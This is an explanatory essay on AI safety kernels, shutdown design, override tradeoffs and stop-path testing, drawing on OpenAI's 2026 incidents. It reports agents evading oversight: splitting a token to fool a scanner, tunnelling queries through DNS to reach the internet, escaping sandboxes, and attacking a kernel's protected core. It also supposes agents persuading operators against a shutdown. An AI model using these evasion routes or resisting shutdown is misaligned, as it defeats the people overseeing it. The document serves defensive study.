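The light at Three Mile Island showed that a relief valve had been commanded to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. A kernel's control screen can easily cause the same confusion. When Control Room marks a job as terminated, it means that the service has accepted the order. The network log shows whether data is still leaving the job's machine, so an operator who is thinking of cancelling a trip needs to see that log next to the kernel's own status.

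The screen should also make conflicts between readings obvious. The operators had a gauge showing that pressure was falling, which did not fit their belief that the reactor had too much water, but the control room was full of alarms and they trusted the level in the tank. For the storage agent, a good screen would show the reading that caused the trip beside any that conflict with it, with the time and source of each. If readings conflict, the operator should leave the stop in place until someone has explained why.

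Within days of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told similar plants when operators could turn the emergency pumps down. They could do so, for example, if the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure. This rule is a good model because the temperature margin measures the danger directly, and an engineer had chosen it before anyone was under stress. A similar rule for the storage agent might allow a cancellation only if the storage service's own records confirm that nobody has read the customer table.

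Users overseeing a long session need to see the whole sequence of actions. In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, a scanner blocked its long-running model from using a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner, but a user who saw only the latest step might well have let it continue. OpenAI has since made it easier for users to inspect these sessions and the monitor's interventions.

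The operator should see exactly what cancelling the shutdown would restore, such as write access to 14 databases or a connection to the internet. The governed system should not write any part of this summary, because it may have caused the trip.

### Should anyone be able to overrule it in the moment?

Some designers would remove the power to cancel a shutdown, at least during an incident. The operators at Three Mile Island were trained and well-meaning, yet they wrongly overrode a safety system within minutes. AI agents make the problem harder because a capable model could write a convincing explanation of why a transfer it made was legitimate, and an engineer who has just woken up may accept it. Persuading the engineer would achieve nothing if the engineer could not cancel the shutdown.

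Dobrin and Chmiel tested a kill switch that sets the limit on what the governed system can do by itself to zero. With the switch on, the kernel refused all 300 of the system's proposed changes to its own code, including 91 harmless ones. In other tests, a genuine order from the operator could normally override the kernel's decision, but the kernel refused the same order while the switch was on. The operator would presumably have to turn the switch off first, as a separate and visible act.

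The objection to locking the kernel against override is that some trips are wrong, and a person on the spot may be the only one who can correct them. The pilots of the Lion Air aircraft needed to be able to turn off MCAS. A locked kernel that wrongly cut off a ventilator's main controller would also be dangerous if the backup then failed.

Both sides have a point, and much of the disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let e be the chance that an operator who wants to cancel is mistaken, H the harm of cancelling a correct trip, c the cost of each hour the system stays stopped, and t the number of hours until a proper reset. Cancelling in the moment is better only if

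e × H < c × t

If a stopped agent costs $20,000 an hour, a reset takes two hours and the harm would be $5 million, then cancelling the shutdown makes sense only if e is below 0.8%. The operator must be right more than 99% of the time when disagreeing with the kernel, which is hard in the middle of the night. For the ventilator, waiting even a few minutes could kill the patient, so cancelling makes sense even if the operator is often wrong.

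The case for locking the kernel is stronger if the agent can persuade the operator. The value of e is an average, but an agent that wanted to continue could wait until the operator was tired or choose the argument that works best on that person. The operator's record on ordinary false alarms would then be little help in predicting how they would respond to the agent.

A locked kernel seems right for agents that can stop safely and wrong for systems that cannot. An intermediate design could let a cancellation take effect after 30 minutes unless a second person objects, which would prevent hasty cancellations but still let operators undo a mistaken stop. Operators could also keep the power to make a stop stricter at any time, for example by killing a job that the kernel has only frozen.

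#### The person who holds the key

Even if nobody can override a kernel while it is running, its owner still writes its policy. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that someone who holds the operator's key can sign a malicious policy or create a false authorisation, and the kernel will accept it.

The signed log lets outsiders detect decisions that depart from the policy, but it helps less if the policy itself is bad, because the kernel's decisions would match it. Somebody would have to read the policy and recognise that it allows something it shouldn't. The log also covers only the actions the kernel allowed, so tracking an operator's use of all four powers would require a log of inhibits, cancellations and resets too.

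Their planned remedy, still a prototype, is threshold signing, in which several people each hold only a share of the key. With a threshold of three out of five, any three shares are enough to produce a valid signature, but no fewer. One dishonest or careless person could no longer change the policy alone.

Threshold signing is best suited to slow decisions, such as changing the policy or resetting the kernel after a serious trip. Anyone worried about a running job should be able to stop it without collecting signatures. Threshold signing protects mainly against one person acting alone. It does not help if all three signers approve a change because they read the same summary, which the agent helped to write.

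### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under paragraph 4, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system or interrupt" it through a stop button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

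The last phrase matters because a button that simply cut the power might leave a task half done, which would not satisfy the law. But the article covers only stops made by people. It does not require an automatic stop or specify who may restart the system. A kernel that nobody can overrule in the moment could therefore comply, as long as it never blocks a person's order to stop.

Another clause requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A lawyer might argue that a trip counts as output, though the clause seems to be aimed at decisions like a rejected loan application. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the same article prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

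Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it would not have covered the training run that OpenAI had to stop by hand in September 2026.

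### How OpenAI restarted after the September run

That run shows what a restart involves in practice. The agent had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's network blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the training environment could still send DNS lookups to the public internet. The agent put its questions into lookups, and a public service passed them on to the chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that four of those questions asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or build a hidden connection.

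OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause followed from the safety case, which, according to OpenAI, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed in one run, every other job that depended on it lost part of its justification. Stopping every job that shares the failed assumption is a good rule, and a company can apply it quickly if each job is already linked to a safety case.

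OpenAI decided to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences. It was right not to make a date one of the conditions, because a deadline would have put pressure on the people checking the repair.

#### What changed before 1 October

OpenAI added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the September access. It also limited DNS lookups to a short list of approved names and record types and began adding detectors for unusual lookups.

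OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These flaws and mistakes let the agents break out of their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had kept a few connections open for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services.

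If OpenAI had repaired only the DNS gap and restarted, the next agent could have used one of these other routes. The company says it found no route that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route that a more determined agent could find. OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the run. It now trains those models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

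The main weakness of this restart is that OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, with limited outside checks. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

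#### Rules for the next restart

Three days before work resumed, OpenAI published guidelines for future decisions of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that they include the head of safety and the chief scientist, either of whom can veto the run alone.

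One person can therefore block a run, while approval needs everyone, the same asymmetry as between stopping a system and resetting it. The reviewers all work for OpenAI, but the guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the case. The guidelines call for records that nobody can edit later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anyone deciding on a reset needs such records because the stopped agent may have had access to its own logs.

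The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert, so a timer that enforces the 30-minute rule would be a stronger safeguard.

OpenAI has also restarted work in stages. After pausing its long-running model earlier in 2026, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The replay was useful but imperfect, because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first restored a narrow, more secure way of running code, then examined each type of work separately. Some jobs resumed under the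 new controls, while others needed more changes first.

#### The model that did not come back

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September run, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Mediafax reports that the company planned instead to start a new run with extra alignment and testing measures.

Repairing the network does not remove what the model has already learned about getting around restrictions. Continuing reinforcement learning might have corrected this, because a penalty makes the model less likely to repeat what it did. But a model penalised for reaching the internet through DNS may learn only to avoid that route, or to avoid it when it expects a monitor to notice. Starting the training again wastes the computing power already used, but it avoids having to prove that the model has unlearned the behaviour.

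A kernel can enforce a decision to stop a model only if the stop covers the model's saved copies as well as its current job. Otherwise, a researcher could load the same model into a new job.

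## How a safety kernel is verified and tested

Operators have three ways to find out whether a kernel will work before they have to rely on it. They can prove that a piece of its code always behaves correctly, have an adversary attack the kernel, or regularly use the kernel to stop a harmless job and check that the job has stopped.

### Proving that errors lead to refusal

Dobrin and Chmiel checked that the Unfireable Safety Kernel fails closed by using proofs, which cover every input and not just those tried in a test. They worked first on a simplified mathematical model of the kernel's checks, then on part of its production code.

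For the model they used Z3, a program that takes a set of logical statements and works out whether they can all be true at once. The property they checked is

∀ σ : (gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed(σ)) ⇒ (allow(σ) ∧ ¬error(σ))

where σ is any state the model can be in. In words, if a gate set to fail closed lets an action through, then the kernel answered "allow" and there was no communication error. Z3 searched for a counterexample, such as a state in which the gate opens although the connection has failed, and established that none exists. In the model, an error or a missing answer therefore always leads to refusal. Dobrin and Chmiel also confirmed that the model can represent a gate set to fail open. Otherwise the theorem might hold only because the model left out that kind of failure.

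A model can differ from the program it describes, so they also used Kani, a tool that checks code written in the programming language Rust. Kani treats a function's inputs as unknowns and determines whether any combination of values breaks a stated property. The function they checked belongs to the circuit breaker, which decides whether the agent's side should contact the kernel. As in electrical wiring, requests pass only when the breaker is closed.

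| State of the breaker | Can a request go to the kernel? |
|---|---|
| Closed, because the kernel has been answering | Yes |
| Open, and the waiting period is not over | No |
| Open, and the waiting period is over | Yes |
| Half-open, with no trial request under way | Yes, as the only trial |
| Half-open, with a trial request under way | No |

The function's inputs have only twelve possible combinations, and Dobrin and Chmiel also wrote an ordinary test that tries all twelve, so Kani adds little for a function this small. Moving the decision into a separate function that the production code calls was more useful, because the code they checked is also the code that runs. The same method could work for larger functions, where nobody could try every case by hand.

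The proof of the production code covers less than the proof of the model. It covers whether the agent's side contacts a kernel that has been failing, but not what it does with a bad reply. Dobrin and Chmiel have tested, but not proved, that a bad reply leads to refusal. Their six tests cover bad and missing replies, including an error from the kernel, a timeout and a forged signature. They have also only tested the code that signs permissions, keeps the log and applies the policy.

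#### What a proof of the decision leaves open

A proof about source code helps only if the operator is running that code. In the Unfireable design, a background program compares a digital fingerprint of the running kernel with one that the operator has signed, and raises an alert if they differ. The kernel is written in Rust, and the compiler rejects the language's "unsafe" features, which prevents most of the memory errors that attackers use to change a program while it runs. Google has attributed about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in its Chrome browser to such errors.

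The production proof also assumes that the breaker has correct information about the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet tested whether an agent could overload the kernel so that the breaker still treats it as reachable when it is not.

A proof about the kernel's decisions cannot show that every action reaches the kernel. For example, the proof would still hold if an agent that pays invoices bypassed the kernel by using a credit card saved in its browser.

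It is hard to prove anything about detectors, because nobody can define "stealing customer records" as precisely as "the connection failed". The theorem also cannot show that a refusal is safe. It covers a fault of commission (doing something forbidden), the kind that Rushby argued kernels can exclude, so a kernel that satisfied it could still cut off a ventilator.

### Attacking the kernel

Adversarial testing can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a theorem about. Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel on an AI system that proposes and applies changes to its own components. They built an exact copy of the production system for these tests because they thought it imprudent to give an agent that was trying to escape access to confidential data.

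The adversary could forge and replay the operator's authorisations, create its own signing keys and disguise the names that mark protected components. It made 6,240 requests for permission: 100 to the decision function alone, 102 to the decision code on a clean virtual machine, and 6,038 to the compiled kernel running with the rest of the application. The kernel blocked all of them, including 3,015 forged orders in the last group, while a genuine order from the operator worked.

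In the most realistic test, an agent whose goal was to escape made 1,000 attempts to modify the system it ran in. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts to change the protected core, which includes the policy, the limits on the agent's autonomy and the kernel itself. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless improvements to other parts, so it was not simply blocking every change. In the kill-switch test, the agent tried 300 more changes and the kernel blocked them all.

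#### How much 704 refusals prove

If each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of 704 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)⁷⁰⁴

which is 5% when p is about 0.4%. So even if the attempts were a random sample of what future attackers will do, the result would not rule out about four successes in every 1,000 attempts.

The test attacks were not a random sample, which makes the numbers harder to interpret. A kernel that rejects one forged order will probably reject the next 3,000 forged in the same way, so the variety of attacks matters more than the count. The tests of the decision function covered eight kinds of attack, such as reusing an old authorisation for a different purpose and replacing the operator's key with the adversary's own, but an attack of another kind might succeed on the first attempt.

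Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their count is not a proof and covers only the kinds of attack they tested. They assumed that the signing key was safe and that the adversary could not alter the settings of the helper program that manages the policy. They checked only the kernel's decisions, not whether the changes it allowed took lasting effect. No outside team has yet attacked a live installation, a test they call the right next step. Other researchers can repeat the proofs and many of the smaller tests from the published code, but the 704 refusals come from the records of a larger system.

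#### Nine mismatches after release

Dobrin and Chmiel first wrote the kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust. Before switching, they sent the same 1,000 generated requests to both versions. The signed replies were identical except in four fields that they expected to differ, such as the time of issue. Both versions also rejected all 17 kinds of attack in a separate set, with the same error codes and reasons.

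A daily comparison sends 570 test requests to the running kernel and its helper program. The first run found nine mismatches that the tests before release had missed, including differences in how the kernel handled malformed requests, the order in which it made its checks and the decisions it reached. The earlier tests had run only a sample of the requests, whereas the daily comparison sends all of them over the real network connection.

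Dobrin and Chmiel traced each mismatch either to the new code or to an outdated expected answer. An error in the test is much less serious than a wrong decision by the kernel, but they had to investigate each mismatch to tell which it was. The two versions differed even though they had agreed on all 1,000 requests, so a perfect score in the attack tests deserves similar caution.

#### Testing detectors and containment

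OpenAI now tests its own containment continuously by having teams of its strongest models attempt escapes like those that preceded the October restart. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines also recommend attacking every service a model could touch, such as a stored copy of the internet. These tests can find a way out of the sandbox, but testers must let the shutdown run to the end to learn whether the kernel would stop an agent that used that route.

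Replaying an old incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in, has similar limits. Recorded agents cannot react to being blocked or hide from a new monitor, and OpenAI's replay ended with an alert rather than a shutdown.

Outside testers may find what a company's own staff overlook. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and systems. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. This work comes closest to testing a safety kernel, but none of the four assignments tests whether Control Room stops a job. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* notes that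 no independent body has published a check of the system.

### Stopping harmless jobs on a schedule

A kernel that passed every test on the day of its release may have broken since then. Suppose that faults which silently disable the stop path occur at an average rate λ, and that the operator tests the path at intervals of T and repairs any fault at once. The chance that the path is broken at a time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). The average over the whole interval is

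PFD = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. This version is for a single channel, a stop path with no backup. When tests are frequent, the result is close to λT/2, because a fault goes unnoticed for about half a test interval on average. The table gives the result for a stop path that breaks once a year on average.

| Time between tests | Average chance that a stop fails | Failures |
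|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | More than 1 in 3 |
| Three months | 11.5% | About 1 in 9 |
| One month | 4.1% | About 1 in 25 |
| One week | 1.0% | About 1 in 100 |
| One day | 0.14% | About 1 in 700 |

Testing a stop path weekly instead of yearly makes it almost 40 times less likely to be broken on average, without any improvement to its parts. With yearly testing, the chance that the path is broken rises above the average late in the year and reaches 63% just before the next test.

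The formula assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, but software doesn't wear out like a valve, and a stop path usually breaks because somebody has changed something. Operators should therefore also test the stop path after every change to the kernel, the engines or the monitoring. If each repair takes three days, that adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of failure, nearly as much as leaving a week between tests. The operator can avoid that risk by pausing the governed system until the repair is finished.

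#### Partial-stroke testing of valves

Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency shutdown valves. A valve that has stood open for years may be stuck, but closing it to find out stops production. In a partial-stroke test, the operator partly closes the valve and then reopens it. This shows that the valve can move but not that it would shut tightly, so the plant must still close it fully from time to time.

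The usual estimate treats the two kinds of fault separately:

PFD = (1 − c) × λ × T_full / 2 + c × λ × T_partial / 2

Here c is the share of faults that a partial test can find, T_full is the time between complete closures and T_partial is the time between partial ones. Suppose a valve develops a dangerous fault once in 20 years and the plant tests it with a complete closure every four years. The valve's chance of failing on demand is about 10%. If the plant adds a partial test that finds 60% of faults and runs it every three months, the chance falls to about 4.4%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that only a complete closure would reveal.

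Partial tests can also cause the shutdown they are meant to avoid, if the valve moves too far. For this reason, many plants install the equipment but don't use it. Some fit a mechanical block that stops the valve from closing fully. The block makes an accidental shutdown very unlikely, but the valve can't protect the plant while the block is in place, so engineers disagree about whether these blocks are suitable.

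#### The equivalent for AI agents

Stopping a harmless AI job is easier than testing a valve because the company can stop one job completely while the others keep running under the kernel's protection.

The test should begin at the detector. Pressing the stop button tests only the last few steps of the stop path, and would have missed the fault in September, when the alert did not lead to an automatic stop. The test job should do something forbidden but harmless, such as trying to contact an outside address that the company controls. The rest of the stop path should then run automatically until the engines refuse the job's next request. A separate program can check the network log to confirm that the job has stopped sending traffic, and record how long each step took.

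The test job should also try to get around the stop, for example by requesting output from a different model, restarting under a new identifier and leaving a small program running on its machine. If it succeeds, the company has found a gap without harm. The kernel should not be able to recognise the test job, or the test might exercise special code that real jobs never use.

Tests on small jobs miss some faults. Suppose that a stop path breaks once a year on average and that weekly stops of small, harmless jobs would find 80% of the faults. The other 20% appear only in large jobs, such as one with 500 agents spread over many machines, which the company tests once a year. The chance that the stop path is broken when it is needed is then about 0.8% from the first group of faults and about 9.4% from the second. The total is about 10%, compared with about 1% if the weekly tests found every fault.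 Testing a large job every three months would reduce the 10% to about 3%.

Regular stops also produce the evidence that outsiders lack. By the same arithmetic as for the 704 refusals, about 300 successful stops in a row would support a claim that fewer than one in 100 fails. The reasoning is sounder here because the test jobs can resemble the company's real jobs. Thirty stops a day would reach that number in ten days, as long as they covered different engines, models and times of day.

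### Looking for engines without the check

Stopping a test job reveals an engine that never consults the kernel only if the job happens to run on that engine. OpenAI also sweeps continuously for such engines with both AI agents and scripts. Using two methods lets the company estimate how many engines both have missed.

Suppose the scripts find 12 uncovered engines and the agents find 10, with 8 in common. The agents have then found 8 of the scripts' 12, or two-thirds. If they find two-thirds of all uncovered engines, the total is

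12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the two methods have found 14 engines, so about one is still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same engines. For example, if the scripts and the agents start from the same list of machines, neither will find an engine on an unlisted machine.

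A company can test its sweeps by deliberately launching an engine the kernel doesn't cover and timing how long they take to find it. This also measures how long a real one could run outside the kernel's control. The team that runs the sweeps shouldn't know when or where the test engine will appear.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

An operator can use a safety case to judge whether all this evidence is enough for a particular job. OpenAI requires one for each research job with agents. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context, so approval for one kind of job does not carry over to another.

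OpenAI is still developing its standard. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. According to 卜, they would make the managers who run the training accountable for the safety case and incident response, including in their performance reviews.

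The main claim about a kernel might be that it can stop a particular job before the job does serious harm. That claim depends on several smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence, and the evidence goes out of date at different times.

| Claim | Evidence | When to collect it again |
|---|---|---|
| Every engine checks with the kernel | Sweeps, tested with planted engines | Continuously, and when new machines arrive |
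| A broken kernel leads to refusal | Proofs, and tests of bad replies | After any change to the kernel's code |
| The detectors notice dangerous behaviour | Attacks and replays of past incidents | For every new model |
| A stop takes effect in time | Stops of harmless jobs | Weekly, and after any change to the stop path |
| The job can stop without causing harm | A review of the task, and practice stops partway through it | When the agent gets a new tool or task |

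If any of these claims is false, the main claim fails, however strong the evidence for the others. For example, a hundred successful stops do not make shutdown safe if the agent's work is dangerous to interrupt. Teams will collect more of the evidence that is easy to get, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the claim with the weakest support.

A safety case can also stay approved long after its evidence is out of date. OpenAI requires a new safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release, but the stop path can break between reviews. Control Room already links jobs to their safety cases, so it could refuse to register new jobs whose safety cases rely on a stop test if nobody had successfully stopped a test job in the past week.
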